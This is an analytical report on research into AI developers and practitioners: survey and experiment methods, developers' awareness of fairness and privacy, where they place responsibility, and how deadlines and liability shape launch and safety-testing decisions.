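A survey can estimate how common a view is if the people who reply resemble those who don't. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* While 7.6% started the survey, the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. Because 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the results are a poor guide to what product managers think. A large sample also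 doesn't correct for who chooses to reply. If worried people are twice as likely to reply as others, a survey will overstate worry however many replies it gets.

Even a large sample can include only a few people from a particular group. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 181 people answered some of the questions. Only 22 answered as people who prioritised meeting deadlines, and 14 of them (64%) said this interfered with ethical considerations. Even if those 22 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%.

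Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In their own survey, they instead asked respondents what one thing worried them most. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud, so the two surveys could give very different impressions of the same person.

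In a workshop, developers work on a problem together, and a researcher can watch an engineer and a lawyer disagree about it. Wang and colleagues worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool that helps developers spot possible harms of language models early on. Researchers can learn from such sessions what help developers want when they have time to discuss it, but they learn less about whether anyone will use the tool in the week before a launch. An engineer may also keep her doubts to herself if her manager is in the room.

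### Observation and records

Ethnographers spend weeks or months inside an organisation, so they can notice choices that nobody would mention in an interview because nobody thinks of them as choices, such as treating a backlog of benefit claims as a fraud problem. Even brief observation can show where people are wrong about how they work. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarise, data scientists placed too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by their models. If asked, they would presumably have said that they used the charts to check their models.

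But observation is slow and covers one team at a time. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work. Staff may behave better when a visitor is present, and the company can refuse entry. Insider research, in which an employee studies her own workplace, avoids the problem of access. Some of the evidence on how companies apply the AI Act comes from this kind of research. An insider sees more than a visitor, but she may be less impartial because the organisation she describes pays her salary.

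Employers also influence this literature through who writes it and what they let researchers study. Five of the Deng review's nine authors gave Microsoft Research as their affiliation, and about a fifth of the papers they reviewed had authors from industry. Deng and colleagues nonetheless report that more than 120 of the papers describe companies giving responsible AI work low priority. The greater danger is probably that companies control what researchers can study. Deng and colleagues point out that when a company pays outside evaluators, it chooses the assessments and controls the terms. Much the same is true of unpaid academics who need a company's permission to do research inside it, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to give that permission.

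Records avoid some of these problems because the people who wrote them were not answering a researcher. A code repository stores the dated history of a program, so it might show that somebody lowered the fraud tool's threshold two days before launch. It would not necessarily show who asked for the change or what alternatives they had considered, and most commercial repositories are private. Court cases can bring out internal emails and sworn testimony, which are important evidence about release decisions at frontier AI companies. But lawyers select that material to win a case, and companies that end up in court may not be typical. Companies also choose what to include in the safety documents they publish. Deng and colleagues included only studies with human participants, so their count excludes research based purely on repositories or documents.

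It is hard to show what caused a decision with any of these methods. If teams with tight deadlines do less testing, the deadline may be the reason, or companies may set tight deadlines for simple products that need little testing. Researchers can address this with an experiment that assigns deadlines at random.

### A field experiment with AI engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied whether biased predictions come from the people who write algorithms or from the data they receive. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each build an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. Each engineer then applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people. The true scores came from an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could measure the error in every prediction.

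Around 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university and did the task as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. The control group received data skewed against women, as often happens when a company trains a model on whatever data it has. The second group received representative data. The third received the skewed data with a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The researchers also randomly varied incentives within each group. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes how students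 faced one of two pass marks and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit. To test for discrimination, the researchers also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates identical except for gender.

Most of the bias came from the data. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. An engineer who looks careless may therefore be responding sensibly to poor data, in which case a manager who blames her mindset has missed the cause. The one-third share is the only effect size in the published four-page summary, which does not state how large the total benefit was.

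The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance (the scatter in their predictions) rather than bias. This matters to the people affected because if the fraud tool's scores for single mothers are too high on average, reducing the scatter still leaves the average too high.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Those who understood the paper were not a random group and may already have been better engineers, so their success may not be due to the paper.

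The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender associations wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. But engineers in the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially men. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. A mixed team might predict better even if none of its members is less biased than the rest.

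The trial departed somewhat from its plan. The registered plan was for 200 hired developers, more than three times as many as took part, and the registration dates from 17 days after the stated start of the experiment. A more serious limit for the study of rights is that the engineers earned their grades and prizes for accuracy on a representative test set, so correcting the bias raised their score. In a company, the test data often have the same gaps as the training data, as with the fraud records that omit everyone whom investigators ignored. Correcting the bias may then leave measured performance unchanged or even lower it. The experiment shows how well engineers remove a bias when doing so raises their score, but not what they would give up to remove it, and none of them had a product to launch.

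### An experiment on responsibility

In *'It wasn't me'* (2024), Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons studied intentions instead of code. They recruited 263 US programmers for a five-minute online survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each programmer read one of two short texts, chosen at random. According to one, leading experts agree that a programmer's main role is technical, that fairness is a matter for specialised teams, companies and governments, and that autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility themselves. According to the other, experts agree that the role is also ethical and programmers share responsibility for combating bias.

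The programmers then rated nine statements about their intentions on a scale from 1 to 7, including "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." They also answered four questions about whether society should make groups more equal. The table divides the sample at the median answer to those four questions and gives each half's average intention to correct bias.

| | Read that programmers are not responsible | Read that programmers share responsibility | Effect size (d) |
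|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| Less supportive of equality | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
| More supportive of equality | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. With a d of 0.39, if we pick one programmer at random from each condition, the one who read about shared responsibility will report the stronger intention about 61% of the time. Nearly all of the effect came from the half of programmers who were less supportive of equality than the median programmer. The median was 2.5 on a scale where 7 means strong opposition to equality, so this half can include people who mildly favour it.

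If the result holds, a message about responsibility works best on the people who most need an ethics course. Román Almánzar and colleagues recommend such training. But no group in their study read a neutral text, so they can't tell whether one text strengthened intentions or the other weakened them. If the other text weakened them, that would be a reason for managers to stop telling programmers that fairness is somebody else's job, and a course might add nothing.

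In the text on shared responsibility, the researchers also urged programmers not to cause further harm to marginalised groups. They then asked whether the programmers would prevent such harm, so the programmers could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The two texts differed in five claims, including one about the moral status of machines, so it is unclear which claim mattered. The programmers answered the questions about equality after reading the text, so the text may have influenced those answers too.

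Most importantly, these programmers could state a good intention without having to repair a dataset or explain a delay to a client. The researchers also recruited computer programmers without requiring that they build AI. The bootcamp engineers had advice available and a grade at stake, and most of them still did not follow the advice.

### Testing a launch decision

No one in either experiment decided whether to release a product. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) came closer by casting participants as managers who had to decide whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending, and varying the arguments about AI bias that they read beforehand. A researcher could study launches with a vignette experiment, in which people judge invented cases whose details vary at random. According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026),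 which used the method to study AI-assisted writing, vignettes let researchers combine factors at will and examine situations that would be too complicated or unethical to stage. For example, researchers could not ethically release a harmful benefits tool to see who objects.

The case could be the fraud tool. A product manager learns that it wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 1.2% of everyone else, and that finding out why would take two months. He must approve the launch or delay it. Three details vary:

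| Detail | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The contract requires a launch in two weeks | The contract sets no date |
| Duty to record reasons | He must write down his reasons, and a regulator may read them | He need not give reasons |
| Severity of harm | A wrongly flagged claimant is paid a day late | A wrongly flagged claimant loses a month's payments |

This gives eight versions of the case, and each participant sees one. Managers who face the duty should have to write their reasons, because just reading about a duty takes no effort.

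Suppose half the managers approve the launch without the duty, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a fall to 40% with it. She accepts a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real fall of this size (the power). With p₁ and p₂ for the two approval rates, the number of people she needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

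The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 50% and 40%, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group and 770 in all. The same 770 people can be used to test all three details, because each detail divides them into two equal groups in which the other two details are equally common.

Few studies of developers are close to this size. An experiment with 200 people, roughly the average for the surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed, would detect the same fall only about 30% of the time. Detecting a fall of five points would take about 1,560 people per group. Regulators may be most interested in whether the duty still works under a deadline, which is harder still to test. If the duty cut approvals by ten points more without a deadline than with one, detecting the difference would take around 3,100 people in total.

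Small samples also make it hard to interpret a study that finds no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts an earlier experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, which found no evidence that a professional code of ethics influenced their decisions. If those 168 people were split into two equal groups and asked one yes-or-no question, the groups' answers would have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The code may therefore have had no effect, or a modest one that the experiment missed. Samples can shrink further when participants choose their own route through a story. In *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024), the students' earlier choices determined which cases they saw, and one of the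 four cases reached only five students.

Even 770 participants would not make the answers realistic. A manager who delays an imaginary launch loses no bonus and disappoints no client, so the share who approve the launch is probably lower than it would be at work. The difference between versions is more trustworthy because the wish to look good affects both, though perhaps not equally. Participants who must give written reasons may infer that the researcher hopes for caution, and some of the fall from 50% to 40% could come from a wish to please the researcher. The researcher could reduce this problem by recording a choice that costs participants something, such as whether they give up part of their payment to see more test results.

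Interviews with 27 product managers could not detect a ten-point fall, but they could show whether the researcher is asking the right question in her experiment. If one manager in ten writes the reasons only after the launch, a random sample of 27 has a 94% chance of including at least one who does. If only half of those managers would admit it, the chance of hearing about it is still 75%. The interviews can't establish how common the habit is, but once the researcher knows of it, she can add a version in which the manager may file his reasons later. She may also learn that most managers would neither launch fully nor wait, the two options she gave them, because they can release a tool to one district first.

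## What developers believe about risk, rights and their own responsibility

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers who asked developers about fairness often found that the developers had never thought of it as relevant to their work. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In their review of responsible AI research, Deng and colleagues describe privacy as the main exception. Developers knew about it because of laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though they usually saw it as a concern for software in general, not for AI in particular.

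Developers in more recent studies are more aware of fairness, transparency and similar aims, and better able to explain why they matter, even when these aims are not part of their job. The size of the change is unclear. In 2024, Oldfield and colleagues found a larger share of developers who considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found in 2019, but the two surveys differed in design and in the people they reached. Other researchers asked developers how aware they had been when they first worked on AI. Most people learn about the problems of a job by doing it, so the developers' answers would show growing awareness even if each new cohort started out no more aware than the last. Vaast's repeated interviews with the same people are better evidence, because the participants described a shift across the field, whatever their own experience with responsible AI. Awareness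 has probably grown, since studies with such different weaknesses produced the same finding.

Developers in the United States and Britain often became aware through a new company policy or the public debate. Those in Germany, Finland and other European countries tend to be more aware, and many mention the GDPR. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, found a similar link between law and awareness. Of the factors it examined, familiarity with AI rules and initiatives, especially the EU's AI Act, was most strongly associated with familiarity with ethical principles. People may learn the principles by reading about the Act, but those who already care about ethics may also be more likely to read about it, and some respondents may have overstated their knowledge of both.

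Deng and colleagues report lower awareness in several studies of Asian developers, who were enthusiastic about technical progress and played down the importance of responsible AI. In one comparison, American developers worried that big data would deepen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese developers hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. They count this optimism as low awareness, but it could also be a different judgement about the technology's effects, since a developer can know that a model may discriminate and still expect it to help poor regions.

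### Why awareness is not skill or priority

Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness from knowledge and attitudes. They define knowledge as the skills and training to deal with a problem, and attitudes as how much people value responsible AI relative to aims such as speed or accuracy. More than 120 of the papers they reviewed describe a lack of expertise, even among people whose job is responsible AI.

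For example, interviews from 2021 to 2025 show that developers who want to use fairness toolkits, software packages for measuring and correcting bias, often do not understand how the metrics differ. For a fraud detector like the invented city's, one common metric, disparate impact, compares how often the tool flags people in each group, whether or not the flags are right. Another, equal opportunity, compares only people who deserve the good outcome, in this case honest claimants, who should not be flagged. Suppose 4% of claims in one group and 1% in another are fraudulent, and in both groups the tool catches half of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. It then flags about 3.9% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, so it looks biased on the first metric and fair on the second. A data scientist who doesn't know the difference can't tell the city what either result means.

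Other developers apply a remedy that does not work. In a 2022 study that Deng and colleagues summarise, participants who regarded sex as a sensitive characteristic tried to prevent bias by deleting it from the data. But other columns, such as part-time work, can reveal much of the same information, and without the data on sex the developer can no longer check for bias. In a 2023 study, many developers ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Since many definitions of fairness are incompatible, a developer who tries enough of them will usually find one that makes the model look fair. These developers were all aware of fairness, but their partial understanding may be more dangerous than ignorance because it produces a reassuring number that a manager will believe.

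Generative AI makes it harder for developers to say what a fair output would be, let alone measure it. A fraud detector either flags a claim or doesn't, but a language model can produce an enormous variety of answers, and it is often unclear which groups an answer affects.

Knowledge also varies between jobs. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, product managers often set ethical guidelines and led risk assessments, while people in development roles checked a model's outputs and its performance across populations. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to traditional measures such as encryption and access control. But familiarity with ethical principles varied more within jobs than between them, so a company cannot assume that all its product managers know the same things.

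The respondents' tendency to consider AI useful is unsurprising given how they were selected. The researchers could not select people by job on Prolific, which supplied many of the participants, so they selected by industry and required participants to use AI tools at least once a week. About half of the respondents who gave their location lived in North America, and only 16 lived in Asia.

Even skilled developers may not put fairness first in their daily work. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the gap between developers' stated values and daily priorities to organisational causes, including a lack of time and staff. A survey could detect this gap by asking developers what they last delayed or cut for the sake of fairness.

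### Which rights and risks developers notice

Four of the surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed compared how developers rank different aims, and privacy came first in all of them, most likely because privacy laws are older and better known than AI laws. Baldwin and colleagues summarise a study by Pant and colleagues, which found that developers were most familiar with privacy and data protection and had a limited understanding of fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.

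Surveys of this kind reveal less about fundamental rights than they may seem to, because researchers usually ask about ethical principles. Baldwin and colleagues listed "respect for human rights" as one principle among others, such as privacy and non-discrimination. A developer could know the principle of respect for human rights well and never have considered whether a claimant flagged by a system can challenge the flag. Developers who rank privacy highly may also disagree about what threatens it.

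*We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024. The developers first named privacy risks unprompted, then ranked five categories of risk by urgency. They did not agree on a ranking, but they concentrated on three categories: how companies manage data, whether models memorise personal information and later reveal it, and harmful applications such as deepfakes. Their reasons often had more to do with people than with technology. Some considered which harms had happened recently, and some considered whether the system served individual users or businesses.

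Part of this disagreement may come from the ranking exercise. To encourage open discussion, Klymenko and colleagues did not specify whether they meant risks to users, developers or businesses. A developer thinking of users and another thinking of her employer's legal bills could have given opposite rankings while agreeing on every fact. The AI Act avoids this ambiguity because it requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But it doesn't remove the influence of recent events, so a provider may still prepare for a repeat of the last scandal and neglect a more likely harm that never made the news.

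The developers Klymenko and colleagues interviewed knew of many ways to protect privacy, but most used only a handful, such as anonymisation. They felt unprepared for future risks, partly because they could not predict what users would do with a model and partly because they found regulation unclear. The researchers sent out their questions in advance, so some participants may have read up on protective methods. The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers approached more than 150 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 17 of them, along with eight personal contacts or referrals, and 13 of the 25 had a doctorate. If developers this educated seldom use the more advanced methods, others probably use them even less.

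An earlier survey by Prybylo and colleagues seems to contradict this. More than half of its 198 respondents, who worked in software teams, said that they used some kind of privacy-enhancing technology. But the two studies sampled different people and applied different standards. A developer who only anonymises data would count as a user in Prybylo and colleagues' survey, and would also fit Klymenko and colleagues' description of developers who have adopted little beyond anonymisation. Developers may also know that a method exists without understanding it. Sarathy and colleagues found in 2023 that developers often lacked a basic grasp of differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's data, and of federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

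Some developers have little control over the data used to train their models. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) points out that developers increasingly adopt pre-trained models because training one from scratch takes more expertise and resources than it used to. A developer who builds a product on such a model may be unable to find out whose personal information it was trained on, even if she ranks privacy highly.

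### Where developers place responsibility

A developer who notices a risk may still think that dealing with it is somebody else's job. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who worked on AI in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they saw themselves as the middle of a chain in which more powerful people set the goals, developers turned those goals into a system, and the users and the system then determined what happened.

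Many developers looked first to the law. One said that an organisation asks whether something is legal before it asks whether it is ethical, and described the ethical question as "nice to think about". Another valued the law because it lets a chief executive do the right thing without having to defend it to shareholders. A legal duty can protect a manager who wants to act well, but it can also lead developers to stop thinking about harms that the law does not mention.

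Developers also relied on their employers. One described their company as highly ethical but could not remember what the letters of its motto stood for. Others left the decision to clients, who for Orr and Davis include customers, senior executives and research funders. One private-sector developer would advise clients and refuse to break the law for them, but otherwise thought the choice was the clients' to make. Another said that clients never raised accountability because they did not understand the algorithms well enough to ask. With the fraud tool, the software company and the city could therefore each assume that the other had questioned the threshold.

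The developers accepted some responsibility, mainly for technical choices. One said there is always someone who tells you "what to do, not how to do it", which leaves developers room to make decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected. Another described having a single afternoon to improve a model, and another admitted that developers often make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience.

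The developers placed part of the responsibility for what happens after release on users. One compared AI developers to gun makers, who do not decide whom to shoot. Some also expected the public to abandon products it considered unethical. That may happen with a chatbot, but a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a different welfare department, and the case handler, not the claimant, uses the tool.

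Several developers held the technology partly responsible, because a system that learns can behave in ways its makers did not foresee. One imagined a medical system that caused a death and argued that this could be an accident, as long as the developers had analysed its safety properly. The argument is reasonable if the analysis was thorough, but it then depends on what the developers did rather than how the machine behaved. Orr and Davis assume that responsibility for technology ultimately lies with people, even though its effects can be unpredictable.

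Orr and Davis interviewed people in only one country, before generative AI spread, but Pant and colleagues later found a similar pattern, in which developers who were unsure where their role ended often shifted accountability to users or senior management. The experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues suggests that a short text about who is responsible can change what programmers say they intend to do, so these beliefs may be less fixed than they sound in an interview.

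### Technicians or moral agents

Some scholars think that developers pass responsibility to others because nobody treats them as capable of carrying it. According to *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article, companies depend on AI developers but marginalise them as moral agents, people who can make moral judgements and answer for them. The article connects this to the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the researcher Griffin argues that companies benefit from treating developers as "code monkeys", or replaceable cogs. She adds that because society does not take developers seriously as moral actors, they do not have to take themselves seriously either.

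The interviews by Orr and Davis support this argument's claim about how developers are treated. One developer described how data scientists are told to maximise profit or clicks but given no moral framework. But the developers interviewed also worried about unintended harm and whether their trade-offs were fair to others, which counts against the idea that they do not take themselves seriously. *Excuses, excuses* likewise draws on earlier studies to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their narrow role. It argues that they lack a professional community that can examine their choices and a workplace that lets them act on their conscience.

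Developers sometimes act on their concerns together. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and Google ended its involvement. Orr and Davis call the campaign successful but isolated. More often, a developer with doubts asks a colleague for informal advice, as Baldwin and colleagues note in their summary of earlier interviews. The advice may be sensible, but the colleague giving it probably works under the same manager and deadline.

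The evidence supports the claim that companies treat developers as technicians better than the claim that developers see themselves that way. Most of the evidence for both comes from developers themselves, and an employer might describe the same workplace differently.

Developers who accept responsibility may also mean different things by it. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), a study based on interviews with 17 AI developers, found that those who judge actions by their consequences typically understand accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance. Such a developer might feel she had met her responsibility once the fraud tool passed its tests, even though the tests would not cover whether she also owed an explanation to a wrongly flagged claimant.

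### Job autonomy and the uncertainty mindset

If developers feel responsible but cannot act, giving them more control over their work might help. A survey of 97 employed computer scientists in the United States bears on this idea. OwnYourAI's *Understanding AI Developers' Decision Making in Design*, a summary on the website of a company that sells AI consulting, describes the survey as exploratory. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and measured four main things:

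| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Job autonomy | Influence over one's tasks, pace and methods (4 questions) |
| Social responsibility | Sense of duty towards the people AI affects and towards society (7 questions) |
| Uncertainty mindset | Whether one sees uncertainty as a threat or an opportunity, and as fixed or changeable |
| Fairness or accuracy | A forced choice about using gender to recommend science and technology courses |

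They also asked how comfortable participants would be dealing with technical and social uncertainties. People who saw uncertainty as opening up possibilities were more comfortable with both. Comfort could lead a developer to investigate an odd result in the fraud tool's tests or to launch without investigating it, and the survey did not measure either response.

Job autonomy explained 21% of the variation in people's sense of social responsibility. If autonomy was the only predictor, the correlation is about 0.46, and roughly 65% of people with above-average autonomy would also have an above-average sense of responsibility, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With only 97 participants, the true share of variation explained could plausibly be from 8% to 36%.

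The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so the survey cannot show that autonomy makes developers more responsible. Managers may give more freedom to people who already act responsibly. Seniority may give people both more freedom and a stronger sense of responsibility. Some respondents may also rate everything highly. To find out whether autonomy has an effect, a company could give randomly chosen teams more control over their work and compare their later decisions with those of the other teams.

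Participants with more autonomy were also more likely to choose accuracy over fairness in the course recommendation scenario. OwnYourAI presents this as a paradox, and it suggests that a stronger sense of duty need not lead to the choice that researchers regard as fair. But the scenario treats leaving out gender as the fair option, which is debatable because ignoring a characteristic does not remove bias, as the developers who deleted the sex column showed. Because the choice was forced, it doesn't show whether a participant who wanted to use gender put accuracy first or believed that better recommendations would help women.

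Some management researchers recommend changing how employees think about uncertainty. NTU Singapore's *Why Some People Thrive in Uncertainty While Others Freeze*, which presents Magni, Gerlach and colleagues' scale for measuring the uncertainty mindset, advises leaders to encourage experiments and make it safe for people to learn from failure. This seems sensible in a test environment, but less obviously so in a benefits office, where a failed experiment may leave a claimant unable to pay her rent.

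### Do developers want what the public wants?

Developers' priorities matter partly because they can differ from those of the people their systems affect. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch and colleagues compared AI developers with a representative sample of Americans and with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. By Deng and colleagues' account, the public gave more weight than developers to transparency, accountability and privacy. Developers were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the crowdworkers leaned towards safety and privacy. A team that followed its own priorities might therefore work hard on equalising the fraud tool's error rates and spend little time explaining a flag to the claimant. The comparison predates ChatGPT, and these priorities may have changed since.

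Tech Brew (2025) reported that, in the more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, academics who study AI were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work. This need not contradict Jakesch and colleagues, because the samples and questions differ. Most of the academics did not work for companies that would have to ask for permission. Someone can also rank privacy below fairness in general and still support a consent rule, which has as much to do with copyright as with privacy.

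O'Donovan and colleagues also concluded that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from a technology tend to be more certain about it. They found more uncertainty among researchers than in the public statements of a few powerful people, some of whom lead AI companies. This suggests that a chief executive's opinion may not represent the view of the profession. But university researchers are not necessarily closest to the decisions this report covers, and a product manager who sees customer complaints every day may know more about a system's harms.

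Surveys of developers also conflict with one another. Jakesch and colleagues found that developers ranked fairness and transparency fairly high, as did Khan and colleagues in 2023. Pant and colleagues in 2024 and Olson and colleagues in 2025 found that developers ranked them below aims such as reliability, safety and accountability. Deng and colleagues think differences in context and sampling probably explain the conflict, and all four survey teams acknowledge such limits.

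The mix of people surveyed could produce a difference of this kind. Khan and colleagues included legal practitioners as well as developers. Suppose 70% of lawyers and 30% of engineers rank transparency high. The overall figure would be 50% in a sample that is half lawyers and 34% in a sample with one lawyer in ten, even though each profession answered the same way in both. This explanation is possible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same questions in each survey and compare people with similar jobs in similar countries.

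In other cases, the findings seem to depend more on what researchers measure than on whom they ask. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, women generally emphasized ethics in their work more than men did, and Pant and colleagues found greater awareness among women. But the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased code. The samples differ, but the simpler explanation is that the surveys recorded what people said about their work, while the experiment measured it directly.

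## How deadlines and competition change safety decisions

A developer may value fairness, know how to test for it and still release a tool without doing so, because other people control the budget, the staff and the launch date. This seems to be common, since more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe responsible AI work losing priority to other AI development. Engineers and data scientists describe much the same thing as responsible AI specialists, which matters because many of the people interviewed are specialists, and specialists in most fields think their work deserves more money. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in a range of roles for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* and found that fairness often lost out to model performance, deadlines and missing features.

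### How pressure reaches a decision

Deadlines and competition usually put pressure on safety decisions without anyone being ordered to skip a safety test. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees generally found their colleagues agreeable, but those colleagues had a product to launch.

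Checking the fraud tool for bias against disabled claimants would require new data. Ethics staff often have no budget for this, so they have to persuade the product team to pay for it from the project's funds. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI teams are severely understaffed because company leaders tend to hire for product development first. The product team also often sets the responsible AI team's schedule, which may leave time for only a superficial check.

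According to Ali and colleagues, leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often consult ethics staff only after training the model. By then, a serious objection means missing the date. Ethics staff had better experiences when they gave advice while the team was still deciding what to build.

Promotion criteria also discourage engineers from investigating possible harms. Companies judge teams by a few headline metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and an engineer who holds up a launch to look into a possible harm puts her career at risk. If she prevents the harm, nothing happens, so she has no result to show at her next review. Frequent reorganisations also break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on. One intern had three managers in three months. Amid such changes, a team can lose unwritten requirements without anyone deciding to drop them.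 Written requirements might survive, but 10 of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed reported no official documentation of fairness requirements.

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. The same intern worked at a company that earned its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. If objectors have to prove harm, a company that tests less is less likely to find a reason to stop.

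It is unclear who could stop a launch. The ethics staff in the study by Ali and colleagues thought that product managers had this power. But *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of generative AI by Smith, Luka and colleagues based on 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people, found that product managers see themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set above them. They could review outputs or protect private data on their own initiative, but they needed the organisation's support to commission an audit or delay a product. Product managers have some reason to play down their power, and ethics staff may not see the instructions that product managers receive. Either way, staff who object to a launch have to go through people above them whose targets depend on it. One ethics worker left his company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches without the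 seniority or protection to do so.

Smith and colleagues also report that committed leaders and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. This figure probably refers to odds, which their statistical method, logistic regression, normally estimates. If so, where 30% of product managers follow a practice without such support, about 86% would follow it with support. Part of this difference could arise because companies with committed leaders may also hire product managers who care more to begin with.

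Start-ups have the least time and money to spare. Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible AI work. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people in small firms knew that they should check their models for bias but had little room to do so while struggling to survive. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on interviews with 23 people at early-stage start-ups, similarly describes resource constraints that threaten a firm's existence. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), by Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, suggests instead that ethics may be more central to the culture of small companies and more bureaucratic in large ones, but it is based on interviews with only seven people, two of them at companies with ten employees. Both accounts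 could be true, because a founder who cares about ethics can quickly decide to postpone a launch but may then be unable to pay next month's salaries.

### The price of an eight-week delay

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model and its safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing. The delay would cost €16 million. If the company releases the model now, there is a 4% chance that it will cause €1 billion of harm. The tests would cut that chance to 1%.

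The delay therefore spares society €30 million of expected harm (3% of €1 billion), which is well worth €16 million. But the company will not pay for all of the harm. Some victims will never learn what caused their loss, and others won't be able to prove it. If the company expects to pay a fifth, the tests save it only €6 million, so it ships. In general, a company that looks only at its own costs will delay if

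s × Δp × H > C

where s is the share of the harm it bears, Δp the fall in risk it expects from the tests, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the delay. Here it would delay only if it bore more than 16/30 of the harm, or about 53%.

Now suppose that the team wrongly believes the tests would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. The decision changes even for a company that would pay for everything:

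| Share of harm the company bears | Fall in risk it expects | Saving it expects from the tests | Decision at a cost of €16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 3 points | €6 million | Ship |
| All | 3 points | €30 million | Delay |
| One fifth | 0.5 points | €1 million | Ship |
| All | 0.5 points | €5 million | Ship |

The company in the first row has an incentive problem. It fully understands the risk, so better information would not help. Even if the tests removed all the danger, they would save the company only €8 million. Lawmakers could change its decision by requiring the tests or by making it bear more of the harm, for example through stricter liability or compulsory insurance.

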